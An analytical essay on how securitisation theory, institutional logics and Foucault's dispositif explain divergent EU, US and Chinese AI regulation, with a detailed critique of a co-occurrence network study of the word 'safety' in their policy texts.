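# Securitisation framings of AI safety across national governance regimes

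## Three theories of how a state comes to treat AI as a security matter

Governments discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence in a small shared vocabulary. "Safety", "security", "risk" and "accountability" recur in laws and policy papers from the European Union, the United States and China. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the same declaration on the risks of the most capable AI systems at a summit at Bletchley Park in England.

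These governments' rules have much less in common. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems mainly as products that companies want to sell. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which produces text and images, cover services that companies offer to the public. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to two models from the American developer Anthropic. The object of regulation, meaning the thing a rule applies to, can be a product, a service, a model, a use, a provider or access to a model, and it affects what officials check. Officials who regulate a product want test results and technical files before the sale, those who regulate a service monitor its output to users, and those who control access need to know who the customer is. A model may pass one of these checks without anyone having carried out the others.

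Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, ask why a shared sense of urgency about AI has not produced comparable rules. The usual explanations are rivalry between the United States and China, the difficulty of coordinating many overlapping institutions, and differences in legal tools. Guo and Zhang object that these all assume governments are regulating the same thing. Their own explanation combines securitisation theory, from international relations, with the sociological idea of institutional logics and the philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of the dispositif. Scholars developed these three ideas separately and for other purposes, and the ideas contradict one another in places.

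### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitisation is the process by which a political community comes to see an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. The theory began as a critique of how scholars in the 1980s were widening the idea of security. Many of them wanted security policy to cover the environment, welfare or migration too. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that they still assumed, like the military thinking they meant to reform, that security exists in the world before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better.

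Wæver dropped both and treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action by being spoken, as a promise or a bet does. A representative of the state who calls a development a security problem thereby "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". In this account, such a problem takes priority over other serious problems because it could undo the political order itself, leaving the state unable to deal with anything else.

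Three years later Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a general framework in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional link between security and survival but allowed it to arise in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. In this framework, a securitising actor, usually somebody with the standing to speak for a state, claims that a referent object, the thing that needs protection, faces an existential threat, meaning one that endangers its survival. The referent object may be a state, a regime, a society or, in later versions, humanity. The actor asks an audience to accept an exceptional measure, which bypasses the usual rules of debate, disclosure or legal process.

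Until then, the actor has only made a securitising move. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a 2016 review article by Thierry Balzacq and colleagues, quotes Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's rule for success: "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

Migration into Europe illustrates these parts. Some European governments have presented migrants as a threat to national cohesion, culture and the welfare system. The minister who makes the claim is the actor, national cohesion is the referent object, and parliament or the voters are the audience. If the audience accepts the claim, the minister can ask for powers, over detention for example, that the audience might have refused in an ordinary debate about jobs and housing.

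Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitisation shows only that the portrayal of a threat was persuasive. An analyst who finds that a government has securitised AI is therefore not claiming that the danger is real or that it is invented.

Eastern Europe during the Cold War shaped Wæver's thinking. The regimes there tied public order to their own survival, so almost any contact with Western society could count as a threat. Western politicians who wanted change had to pursue it without giving those regimes a pretext to invoke security. Wæver used the term desecuritisation for the return of an issue from security to ordinary bargaining, which he generally preferred: "less security, more politics!" The same history shows how a securitising move can fail, and speakers who invoke security risk losing their authority when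 it does. By Wæver's reading, the regimes collapsed from the centre in 1989 because members of the elite had stopped believing in the order they were supposed to defend, and nobody would demand obedience.

Wæver also doubted that every grave danger should be treated as a security matter. Environmental harm is mostly unintentional, whereas security policy developed around conflicts between deliberate adversaries, with the state as the defender. The same doubt applies to AI. A hostile government using a model to attack a power grid fits this tradition well, but a hospital system that fails because its developers tested it badly fits poorly, even though a minister may call both "AI safety" issues.

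### Audiences and bureaucratic routine

The 1998 framework is weakest in its treatment of the audience. It requires only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and it gives no way to measure resonance. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change gradually, and an analyst who infers acceptance from a policy change cannot then use it to explain that change.

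The review by Balzacq and colleagues suggests looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement empowers the actor. It draws on Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair, then prime minister, failed to win the moral support of the public but won the formal agreement of Parliament, which was enough to go to war. The distinction matters for AI because an executive agency can sometimes act under powers that a legislature granted years earlier for another purpose. The enabling audience may then be a handful of officials, or it may have consented before the technology existed.

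A related difficulty is that, as Balzacq argued, a claim about security takes its meaning partly from its setting, including the history and culture of the listeners. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, similarly complained that the original framework covers only the speech of dominant actors and only the moment of intervention. Vuori has defended the speech-act reading, partly because it treats people as responsible for choosing to invoke security. If context alone explains the outcome, it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for that choice.

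The dispute affects how the theory applies to China. Most applications concern democracies, where "normal politics" means open debate and legal limits that an emergency then suspends. According to the Balzacq review, Vuori holds that securitisation follows the same logic elsewhere, since all rulers need to protect their legitimacy. Other scholars, including Felix Ciută and Claire Wilkinson, deny that security has a single logic. *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea, 2023), a review of 171 papers from 15 journals, lists the theory's eurocentrism among the field's current concerns. Any finding on whether China has securitised AI therefore depends on a prior judgement about what counts as normal politics there.

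Didier Bigo and others, whom reviewers often group as the Paris School, made a second amendment. They moved attention from speeches to the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whom Bigo calls insecurity professionals. These officials share methods, databases and a way of recognising danger. Through them, migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking came to form what Bigo termed a "security continuum", in which officials handle quite different problems with the same tools. This can happen without a minister announcing an emergency. Tugba Basaran, whose work the Balzacq review discusses, found that ordinary laws had created the airport waiting zones where states hold people at the border, so a measure that looks exceptional may rest on routine legislation.

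This amendment weakens the link between security and emergency powers. According to the 1998 book, as quoted in Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, successful securitisation requires existential threats, emergency action and the breaking of rules in relations between the units involved. Critics have since observed that securitising actors in liberal democracies do not always turn to exceptional policies. Many cases of security talk do not count as successful securitisation if emergency action is required, but without that requirement the theory needs another way to distinguish security measures from ordinary regulation.

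### Threat, risk and normal politics

Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) disputes the view that risk has simply become the new security. Corry distinguishes a threat, which directly causes harm, from a risk, which is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a badly maintained dyke or an untested piece of software. The two call for different kinds of politics, because a state can try to defeat a threat but manages a risk, usually for as long as the condition lasts.

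*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) built on this distinction to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells later adapted its framework to sort US statements on AI. The framework has three columns, including one for issues that stay out of security politics altogether.

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Normal politics |
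|---|---|---|---|
| How the speaker presents the issue | Something will directly harm a valued referent object and endanger its survival | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure, adapt and modify the thing in question |
| What the speaker calls for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and greater resilience | The greatest benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
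| What the framing justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Compromise between competing goals |

Threat-based and risk-based framing both use security language. Threat-based framing names an adversary and calls for urgent defence, while risk-based framing describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precaution and routine management. A warning that a rival state will use a stolen model to design weapons is threat-based. A demand that developers test every large model before release, because nobody can foresee all its failures, is risk-based. A government that weighs the cost of such testing against lost growth, without appealing to security, is practising normal politics.

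Scholars disagree about whether the middle column is securitisation. Corry held that riskification is a distinct kind of speech act with its own rules. Rhinard's research group follows Thomas Diez and colleagues in placing riskification and securitisation on one scale, which runs from normal policymaking through degrees of riskification to the classical emergency. The disagreement matters for AI because so much AI regulation uses the word "risk". Most of the world's AI rules may count as securitised if riskification is included, but very few do if it is not.

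Morsut and Rhinard (2025), who use the wider reading themselves, warn in *The collective securitisation of climate change* that without clear criteria researchers can label any new practice as securitisation. They propose examining three kinds of evidence together. The first is language, which presents a threat through dramatic images and calls for immediate action, and a risk as a vulnerability that needs monitoring. The second is who takes charge, since a threat tends to bring in high-level authorities and often the armed forces, while a risk elevates technical experts. The third is the tools used, which range from military means to analytical models, guidelines and assessment matrices. A document that mentions security repeatedly but leaves the same experts using the same guidelines would score low on the second and third.

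Speakers do not always say that they are treating an issue as a security matter, either. Rhinard and colleagues found risk-oriented securitisation that officials presented as "business as usual". Dutch flood protection is an example. Heleen Mees and Jana Surian, in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023), compared 19 policy documents and interviewed seven policymakers and experts. The Netherlands has a special law on flood protection, a commissioner to carry out the programme, and a fund of about 1.25 billion euros a year. These arrangements grew out of a long history of fighting the water, and the documents present the risks as manageable. Heat and drought have no comparable arrangements, although climate change also worsens them. The physical danger alone does not explain this difference, which seems to owe much to the organisations that already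 existed.

Risk-based framing sounds milder, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer it for AI because they think it allows longer-lasting and more cooperative responses. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) are less comfortable with it, because experts can extend their control gradually and out of public view, and precautions against everyday dangers continue as long as the dangers do, which is indefinitely. A threat-based claim at least has to be made openly, where opponents can contest it.

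### When humanity is the referent object

Many warnings about AI describe a threat to everyone. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver gave the name macrosecuritisation to securitisation whose referent object is larger than a state, usually humanity. A threat at this level can bring many smaller securitisations under it, so that national measures appear as parts of a common effort. The question of the audience becomes even harder, because no body comparable to a parliament, which can vote on behalf of a nation, can accept a claim on behalf of humanity. Buzan and Wæver conceded that analysts may find the relevant audiences almost impossible to identify.

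The same danger can also lead to opposite policies, depending on whether it is framed as a threat to humanity or to the nation. If very capable AI endangers everybody, the natural remedy is for governments to slow down together, but if the danger is that a rival will have it first, the remedy is to speed up alone. Nathan Sears, in a 2023 dissertation on great-power rivalry and macrosecuritisation failure, argued that this rivalry defeats attempts to act for humanity as a whole. Great powers must agree before a common response can take hold, and each has reason to fear that its own restraint will help the other. Leaders then treat the danger as a question of national survival, and the claim that it threatens humanity loses force even if nobody refutes it.

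Climate politics suggests another way such claims can have little effect. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe studied international climate debates that made heavy use of apocalyptic images, and found that they rarely led to extraordinary measures. The debates instead supported ordinary risk management, which needed the images to seem legitimate. For AI, Sears's argument predicts that warnings about threats to humanity will give way to national programmes aimed at rivals, whereas Methmann and Rothe's finding suggests that the warnings will continue, in the opening paragraphs of documents that go on to cover testing procedures and reporting forms.

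### How an alarm becomes a rule

A successful securitisation convinces an audience that AI is dangerous, but it does not settle whether an official should inspect a factory, a website or a customer list. Institutional logics are one way to explain that choice.

An institutional logic is a settled pattern of practices, rules and assumptions that an organisation uses to define problems and decide how to handle them. Roger Friedland and Robert Alford set out the idea in 1991, arguing that the main institutions of Western society, such as the market, the bureaucratic state, democracy and the family, each have their own logic, made up of material practices and symbols. Patricia Thornton, William Ocasio and Michael Lounsbury developed this into a general approach to organisations in a 2012 book. In the migration example, a border force sees a new arrival as an identity to verify, an employment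 ministry sees a possible worker, and an asylum court sees a person with a claim to protection. These habits exist before any minister's speech raises the alarm, and each organisation responds to the alarm by doing more of what it already knows how to do.

Research on securitisation has reached a similar conclusion. Barquet and colleagues criticise the assumption that a security framing enters a policy field easily, whatever the existing conditions. They argue that the division of government responsibilities, existing ideas about danger, and established networks of interested parties can alter or block it. In the four cities they studied, Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen, local memories of past disasters and the influence of technical experts also mattered. Risk thinking took a different form in each city, but in all four it tended to remove climate adaptation from political debate.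 The evidence shows that existing institutions can alter a security framing, but because it comes from three wealthy European democracies, it does not show how far they would do so across, for instance, the EU and China.

Foucault's concept of the dispositif, usually translated as "apparatus", deals with the tools. In a 1977 interview he described it as a mixed collection of discourses, institutions, buildings, laws, administrative measures, scientific statements and moral propositions, "the said as much as the unsaid". The dispositif proper is the system of relations between these elements. It arises in answer to an urgent need, then takes on purposes that nobody planned. Foucault's example was the prison, which was supposed to deal with crime but unexpectedly produced a closed world of habitual offenders. During the nineteenth century, the authorities and others found uses for that world.

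Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller later separated two things that Foucault's term combines. Political rationalities are the ways of reasoning that let people think of an object as something to govern. Technologies of government are the practical means of intervening, such as classifications, standards, forms and audits. The second category bears most directly on the object of regulation. Because officials cannot inspect "safety" itself, somebody must first divide the world into files, services or users. Officials can then inspect a technical file, a register of services or a list of people with access to a model.

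European border control shows how the three theories can work in sequence. Securitisation explains how migration rises on the political agenda when ministers present it as a threat and legislatures accept the claim. The logic of policing then makes it a question of identification, where another organisation might have treated it as one of labour or welfare. The EU's shared databases then turn the traveller into a record that an officer can search. Balzacq studied these systems and argued that linking them extended the reach of security work and changed the professional identity of some of the people who used them. For AI, the same sequence would begin with a warning about dangerous systems, continue through the habits of a product regulator or an intelligence agency, and end with a rule about a certificate or an access list.

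### Where the theories disagree

The steps do not always happen in this order. Jef Huysmans observed that technical systems often come before the political framing and shape it. Officials who already have a database look for problems it can solve. The third step then happens first, and the speech that seemed to start the process only gives a public reason for what was already under way.

Wæver and Bigo disagree mainly about whether a decisive utterance or slow routines turn an issue into a security matter. The order of events can help settle this for AI. If officials were testing, licensing or screening AI models before any leader spoke of a threat to survival, the speech explains little. If these tools appear only after the speech and disappear once the speaker loses the audience's support, the explanation from routine is doubtful. Securitisation theory in general would be weakened if the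 relevant audience plainly accepted that AI threatened its survival and the government carried on as before. It would be equally weakened if a government took exceptional measures that nobody had justified by a threat. Critics add that the theory may not be specific enough to be proved wrong. A contributor to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva argued that the theory describes a process without supplying a full causal theory, and that it neglects the contest between rival speakers.

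An institutional logic is settled, so a regulator should read AI next year much as it did last year, whereas a dispositif keeps shifting as the people who run it respond to its unplanned results. A government that changed the object of its AI rules within a year or two, with the same agencies and statutes in place, would count against an explanation from institutional logics. So would two governments with very different institutions that independently arrived at the same unit. Friedland and Alford's theory can still accommodate a rapid change, because they expected the logics within a society to contradict each other, and a new leadership can favour one over another. But if an analyst attributes every change of policy to a new logic, the theory no longer explains the changes.

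The dispositif is the hardest of the three theories to test. It covers laws, buildings, moral propositions and things left unsaid, so almost any finding can be made to fit it. The concept adds something only where the instruments of regulation have an effect of their own. If a legislature decides what it wants to control and officials then design the tests and registers this requires, the unit of regulation follows from the aim, and an ordinary account of lawmaking would explain it just as well. The concept gains support if existing instruments shape the legislature's choice, for example if a legislature chose to regulate AI as a product because laboratories, standards and inspectors for products already existed.

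### Five questions to put to each case

Securitisation theory supplies the first four questions below. *Securitisation Theory*, E-International Relations' introduction for students, gives a shorter version: security for whom, from what and by whom. The fifth question comes from the other two theories, and a study of speeches alone would miss it.

1. What does the government set out to protect? The answer may be a state, a regime, a market, the rights of individuals or humanity, and one document may name several.
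2. From what? A named adversary points to threat-based framing, and a condition such as poor testing to risk-based framing. If the text speaks only of costs and benefits, the issue may not have left normal politics.
3. Who makes the claim, and to whom? The audience that counts is the one whose agreement gives the speaker the power to act, and this is often a legislature or an agency.
4. What measure follows? An exceptional measure bypasses debate, disclosure or legal process. A new reporting duty under an ordinary statute does not, however alarming the preamble.
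5. To what unit does the rule attach? The operative clauses usually settle this, since they specify what a company must submit, register, label or withhold.

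## A study of "safety" in EU, US and Chinese policy texts, and what its numbers can bear

Guo and Zhang's evidence that governments use the same words but regulate different things comes from the wording of official texts. The two, who work at Beijing Foreign Studies University and the Geneva Graduate Institute, submitted their study to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in January 2026. They took it as given that the EU, the United States and China had all securitised AI. They reasoned that if each government's institutional logic had then turned the same alarm into a different object of regulation, the word "safety" should appear alongside different words in each government's texts.

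### Three predictions about one word

For the EU, Guo and Zhang expected a legal-bureaucratic logic, which treats a threat from AI as a possible infringement of rights and the legal order. They predicted that the legal category "high risk" would be the best-connected term in EU texts, and that procedures such as conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale, would be the most influential. They also expected "safety" to appear near terms about fundamental rights and the market.

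For the United States they expected a market-liberal logic, in which safety is a matter of probability that regulators weigh against lost innovation. "Risk" would therefore replace "safety" as the central term, and influence would be spread across sectors such as finance and employment. "Safety" would appear alongside engineering terms such as "robustness" and "reliability", and alongside "harm" and "bias".

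For China, Guo and Zhang expected a holistic state logic, which treats development and security as inseparable and puts political order first. They predicted that *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, would be a "super-node" linking technical safety to national security, that the most influential terms would concern online content, and that *anquan* would appear near "stability" and "society".

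### How the study turns documents into networks

The study covers laws, executive instruments and strategic frameworks from 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang do not list all the texts, but they give one example for each jurisdiction: the EU's AI Act, China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

A program cleaned the texts and split them into tokens, the units it counts, treating fixed expressions such as "high risk" as single tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program split the Chinese texts using standard software and a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. It then moved a 15-token window through each text, one token at a time, and counted two terms as co-occurring whenever they fell inside the same window. Guo and Zhang chose 15 tokens to roughly match the length of a complex clause in a policy document.

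Common words co-occur often by chance, so a raw count would say little about a special connection. The study therefore used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so if they were scattered independently. P(x) is the share of all windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ ( P(x, y) / ( P(x) × P(y) ) )

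NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / ( −log₂ P(x, y) )

The second step, normalisation, keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that neither appears without the other.

Guo and Zhang used these scores to build a network for each jurisdiction, with terms as nodes and associations as links. They removed links with negative scores, but kept the links of certain words, including "AI" and "safety", whenever the raw number of shared windows passed a minimum. They made this exception because NPMI tends to give low scores to words that occur everywhere. Part of the prominence of "safety" in the networks therefore comes from the exception.

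Guo and Zhang use two measures of a term's importance, both based on the links between terms. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms to which a term is linked, and they take it to show what a government sees as the central problem. Eigenvector centrality gives each term a score proportional to the sum of the scores of the terms linked to it, weighted by the strength of the links. They call the terms that score highest on this second measure the "execution core" and interpret them as the points through which authorities exercise power. That interpretation goes well beyond the mathematics, because a high eigenvector score shows only that a term belongs to a tightly linked cluster, which could reflect an administrative procedure or a list that one document repeats.

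### What Guo and Zhang found

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term (degree centrality) | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Most influential term (eigenvector centrality) | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generation/synthesis (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
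| Object that the study infers | certifiable product | optimisable system | socio-technical infrastructure |

Guo and Zhang regard all three predictions as confirmed. In the EU texts, "conformity assessment" is in the core alongside "notified body" (an organisation authorised to check products) and "quality management". They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a chain of certificates before it reaches the market, and that it understands safety as the absence of harm to health, much as it does for machinery or medical devices.

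In the US network, the core is education, employment, finance, justice and health. The term closest to "safety" is robustness, followed by reliability (0.342). The study infers from this that American officials regard safety as an engineering property, a measure of how well a system performs under stress, and leave each sector to decide how much risk to accept.

The Chinese core concerns generated content and its labelling. "Evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225) follow "stability" in the list of terms closest to *anquan*. "Grading" and "filing" are a little further down. Guo and Zhang describe the object as infrastructure that the state keeps stable at every stage, from training data to model output for users.

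### The argument for structural incommensurability

Guo and Zhang use the term "structural incommensurability" for a condition in which states use the same words to govern different objects, so that their rules cannot be translated into one another. They build on the work of the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who studied how people make unlike things comparable by measuring them on a common scale. On this view, governments can coordinate their rules only if they share a standard for interpreting and recognising the results of each other's systems. Guo and Zhang argue that the EU measures effects on rights, the United States measures harm within particular sectors, and China measures risks to order. They find no rule for converting one of these measures into another, and conclude that technical adjustments cannot bring the systems into line.

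The term "incommensurability" is best known from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which argued that scientists working in different paradigms in a sense see different worlds. Guo and Zhang use the term differently. In their account, policymakers can read and understand each other's documents and sign joint declarations, and the failure comes later, when the same word sets off different administrative procedures.

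They also distinguish their concept from a use Espeland and Stevens discuss, in which people insist, often for strategic reasons, that something they value is beyond comparison. No government claims this about safety. Their word "structural" means that the obstacle lies in institutions and would therefore remain even if every government sincerely wanted to cooperate.

If the argument holds, the usual explanations for the lack of common rules lose their shared premise. An explanation based on great-power rivalry, for example, would no longer have a single asset for states to compete over. The argument depends on inferring objects from patterns of words, so the reliability of those patterns matters a good deal.

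### Recovering the counts behind the scores

Guo and Zhang do not state how many windows each corpus contains, so the totals below are calculated from the figures in their tables. For the EU, they print the counts 1,626, 975 and 715 beside the score for "health". The columns do not seem to match their headings, because 1,626 appears in every row under a heading for shared windows, but it can only be the number of windows that contain "safety". On this reading, "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety".

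The only unknown left in the formula is the total number of windows, and a total of about 7,440 gives the printed score:

- P(safety, health) = 715 / 7,440 = 0.0961
- P(safety) × P(health) = (1,626 / 7,440) × (975 / 7,440) = 0.0286
- PMI = log₂ (0.0961 / 0.0286) = 1.75
- NPMI = 1.75 / 3.38 = 0.517

The same total also reproduces the printed value of 0.319 for "security", which appears in 866 windows, 460 of them shared with "safety". The columns in the US table don't match their headings either, and its figures imply a total of about 2,010 windows. In the Chinese table the columns match their headings, and the total is about 6,200.

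| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All windows (calculated) | about 7,440 | about 2,010 | about 6,200 |
| Windows with "safety" or *anquan* | 1,626 (22%) | 280 (14%) | 2,294 (37%) |
| Closest term, and windows that contain it | health, 975 | robustness, 15 | stability, 135 |
| Windows that contain both | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Printed NPMI | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Highest possible NPMI for a word with 135 windows | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

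The scores are not comparable across jurisdictions because the highest possible score falls as the anchor, "safety" or *anquan*, becomes more common. The last row shows this maximum for a word that appears in 135 windows, all of which also contain the anchor. In that case, the formula reduces to the logarithm of (all windows / windows with the anchor) divided by the logarithm of (all windows / 135). The result is only about 0.26 in the Chinese corpus, where *anquan* is very frequent, compared with 0.38 in the EU corpus and 0.73 in the American one.

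In the Chinese texts, 95% of the windows with "stability" also contain *anquan*, whereas in the EU texts 73% of those with "health" contain "safety". But the study's summary table gives 0.242 for stability and 0.517 for health, so the higher score does not mean that the EU ties safety to health twice as tightly as China ties *anquan* to stability. Rankings within one corpus avoid this problem but have a related one, because among words that always appear near the anchor, the more frequent word gets the higher score. All 75 windows with "rights and interests" contain *anquan*, yet "stability" ranks higher even though seven of its windows do not.

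The totals also make it unclear what a window contains. The window advances one token at a time, so there are roughly as many windows as tokens. Guo and Zhang's appendix lists 49 American terms whose frequencies add up to 1,934, or about 96% of the 2,010 positions. In ordinary English, words such as "the", "of" and "should" would make up a large part of the text. The program therefore probably removed everything outside a dictionary of policy terms before running its windows, though this is an inference. A fifteen-token window would then cover far more than a clause of the original text.

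The corresponding share is about 80% for the EU (5,922 of 7,440) and 35% for China (2,175 of 6,200). The Chinese list includes everyday verbs such as "add", "adopt" and "accelerate", which have no counterpart in the other two lists. If more ordinary words were left in the Chinese corpus, a Chinese window covers a shorter stretch of text than an American one, and the three networks do not measure association over the same distance.

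### One sentence in an American white paper

A 15-token window that moves one token at a time covers each occurrence of a word 15 times, so a word found in 15 windows occurs once. "Robustness" and "reliability" each have 15 windows in the US corpus. The finding that American policy treats safety as an engineering property is therefore based on one occurrence of each word.

The counts also indicate how far apart the words were. Neighbouring tokens share 14 of their 15 windows, and tokens three places apart share 12. "Robustness" shares 14 windows with "safety" and "reliability" shares 12, so "robustness" was probably next to "safety" and "reliability" three places away. A sentence in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) has exactly this arrangement. It lists "reliability, privacy, robustness, safety" among the characteristics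 of trustworthy AI, and describes a framework that another agency was still writing at the time.

Other figures point to the same document. The most frequent term in the US corpus, with 209 occurrences, is "automated system", which is what the Blueprint applies its principles to. "Finance" occurs six times in the corpus and six times in the Blueprint's first 47 pages. "Auditor" has 30 windows, which implies two occurrences, and auditors appear twice in those pages. The same pages use "safety" 25 times, compared with 26 in the entire US corpus. The US corpus therefore seems to consist mostly or entirely of this one white paper, though this is an inference because Guo and Zhang do not list their documents.

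The corpus can hardly include the full text of Executive Order 14110, the study's American example. The order's opening sections, as printed in the Federal Register, contain "safety" five times and the Blueprint contains it 25 times, which together exceed the corpus total of 26. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is probably missing too. Its passage defining reliability uses the word "reliability" twice, but the corpus contains that word only once.

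The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in October 2022, before the study's period begins. The document states that it is non-binding and is not US government policy. It covers civil rights, privacy and access to services, and largely leaves national security and defence to separate policies. A corpus that included the whole of Executive Order 14110, which links safe AI to biological, cyber and infrastructure dangers, might have placed "safety" closer to security than to robustness.

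The Blueprint may also explain the American "execution core". The core's five terms (education, employment, finance, justice and health) are the areas that the White House office called "sensitive domains". The Blueprint repeats this list, with small variations, on several pages. Words that repeatedly appear together in a list have strong links to one another, which raises their eigenvector centrality. "Finance" occurs six times and has one of the highest scores in the network, 0.401, while "safety" scores 0.005.

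Guo and Zhang interpret the core as a sign that the United States delegates responsibility to sector agencies and the market. But the list in the Blueprint identifies areas where people need extra protection, such as ethical review and limits on the use of their data. The degree scores also fit a market-liberal logic poorly, since "right" is linked to a larger share of terms in the US network (0.367) than in the EU network (0.306). American policy may well work sector by sector, but these numbers are not evidence that it does.

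Even with a corrected corpus, the study would cover two US administrations with opposed policies. Donald Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 by the end of January 2025, when the Federal Register (2025) published instructions for reviewing the measures taken under it. A single network for 2023 to 2025 would merge the two administrations' policies and might not describe either accurately.

### Health and procedure in the EU texts

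The link between safety and health in the EU corpus is much better supported. According to Guo and Zhang, "health" occurs 83 times in that corpus. About 73% of the windows containing "health" also contain "safety", compared with only 22% of windows overall, so the link does not depend on a single sentence or on any comparison with other countries. It plausibly comes from the AI Act, which repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together as the interests it protects.

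This supports part of the first hypothesis, which predicted fundamental rights and market terms but didn't mention health. "Fundamental rights" scores 0.199. The study's summary of the five closest terms includes "internal market" (0.194) but leaves out "fundamental rights" and several other terms that score higher than "internal market". This selection makes the product interpretation look a little tidier than the full list does.

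The procedural core also has reasonable support. Its terms occur between 31 and 84 times each, and a law about certifying products would naturally mention conformity assessment, notified bodies and technical documentation together. Evidence that power lies in these procedures has to come from the legal provisions and from what inspectors do, not from the clustering of terms.

One conclusion about the EU looks poorly supported. Guo and Zhang observe that conformity assessment is absent from the terms closest to "safety", and infer that safety is the goal and bureaucracy a separate mechanism for reaching it. But "technical documentation" and "notified body" both appear further down the same list. The study's tables are also inconsistent. "Notified body" has a frequency of 66 in the appendix but only 15 windows in the list, which a single occurrence could produce. "High risk" has a frequency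 of 440 in the appendix and appears twice in the list, each time with 15 windows. The program seems to have missed most occurrences of these compound terms when it calculated their distance from "safety". Conformity assessment may be absent for the same reason.

### The breadth of *anquan*

*Anquan* appears in 37% of the Chinese windows, whereas "safety" appears in 22% of the European and 14% of the American ones. Because *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", a fairer comparison would count the English windows that contain either word. In the published EU counts, 1,626 windows contain "safety", 866 contain "security" and 460 contain both, so 2,032 windows, or 27%, contain at least one. The American share is 25% (280 + 285 − 67 = 498 of 2,010). *Anquan* is still more common, but by a smaller margin, and the choice of documents will have affected the result.

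The claim that *anquan* is a super-node is weaker. The degree scores are all multiples of 1/49, which implies that each network has 50 terms and that *anquan* is linked to 14 of the other 49. "Safety" also has 14 links in both the EU and US networks, so *anquan* ranks first in China only because the other Chinese terms have fewer.

Guo and Zhang argue that the Chinese term *anquan* plays a different kind of role from "safety", as a bridge between technical terms such as "model" and "algorithm" and political ones such as "society". Their appendix includes a standard measure of bridging, betweenness centrality, which counts how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051, almost the same as "safety" in the United States (0.050) and less than "safety" in the EU (0.093). The main bridges in the Chinese network are "R&D" (0.298) and "algorithm" (0.286), while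 "service provider" and "model" score well below both.

The network also cannot show that Chinese policy has erased the distinction between technical safety and national security. A program that counts one word will produce one node, whether or not officials keep the two meanings apart. To find out, someone would have to sort the 196 occurrences by meaning, or treat compounds such as "national security" and "network security" as separate terms.

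"Stability" is similarly ambiguous. The Chinese word, *wending*, can refer to a society at peace or to a computer service that keeps running, and the counts do not separate these uses. Its 135 windows amount to about nine occurrences, compared with about seven for "evaluation" and about three for "filing". The study's summary still lists "filing" among the five closest terms, although it omits six terms with higher scores, including "principles" and "threat". About nine uses of an ambiguous word are weak evidence for Guo and Zhang's conclusion that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with social order.

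Like the American core, the Chinese one may come from a formula. Its leading terms are "generation/synthesis", "identifier", "content", "add" and "service provider". Together they nearly make a sentence about service providers adding identifiers to synthetic content, which China's labelling rules require. The cluster is evidence that one set of rules applies to content and the companies that supply it, but weak evidence for the larger claim that China's AI governance mainly targets the flow of information.

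### From different words to different objects

Even if every score were sound, the networks would show only that three governments surround "safety" with different words. Guo and Zhang would still need to show that "safety" refers to different things in each government's texts. A pharmacist's handbook and a customs manual may both concern the same box of tablets, though one surrounds "medicine" with dosages and the other with import licences. Pharmacists and customs officers have different questions about the tablets, and an answer that helps one may be useless to the other. Much of what Guo and Zhang describe fits this weaker claim, that the governments are asking different questions about the same thing.

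The differences could also be due to the type of document. A statute contains procedures, a white paper on civil rights contains examples of discrimination, and a rule on labelling contains instructions about labels, whichever government writes them. The study does not control for this. It could have compared a law from one jurisdiction with a law from another, or measured how much the networks for two American documents differ. If texts from the same government differed as much as texts from different ones, the networks would be weak evidence of national logics.

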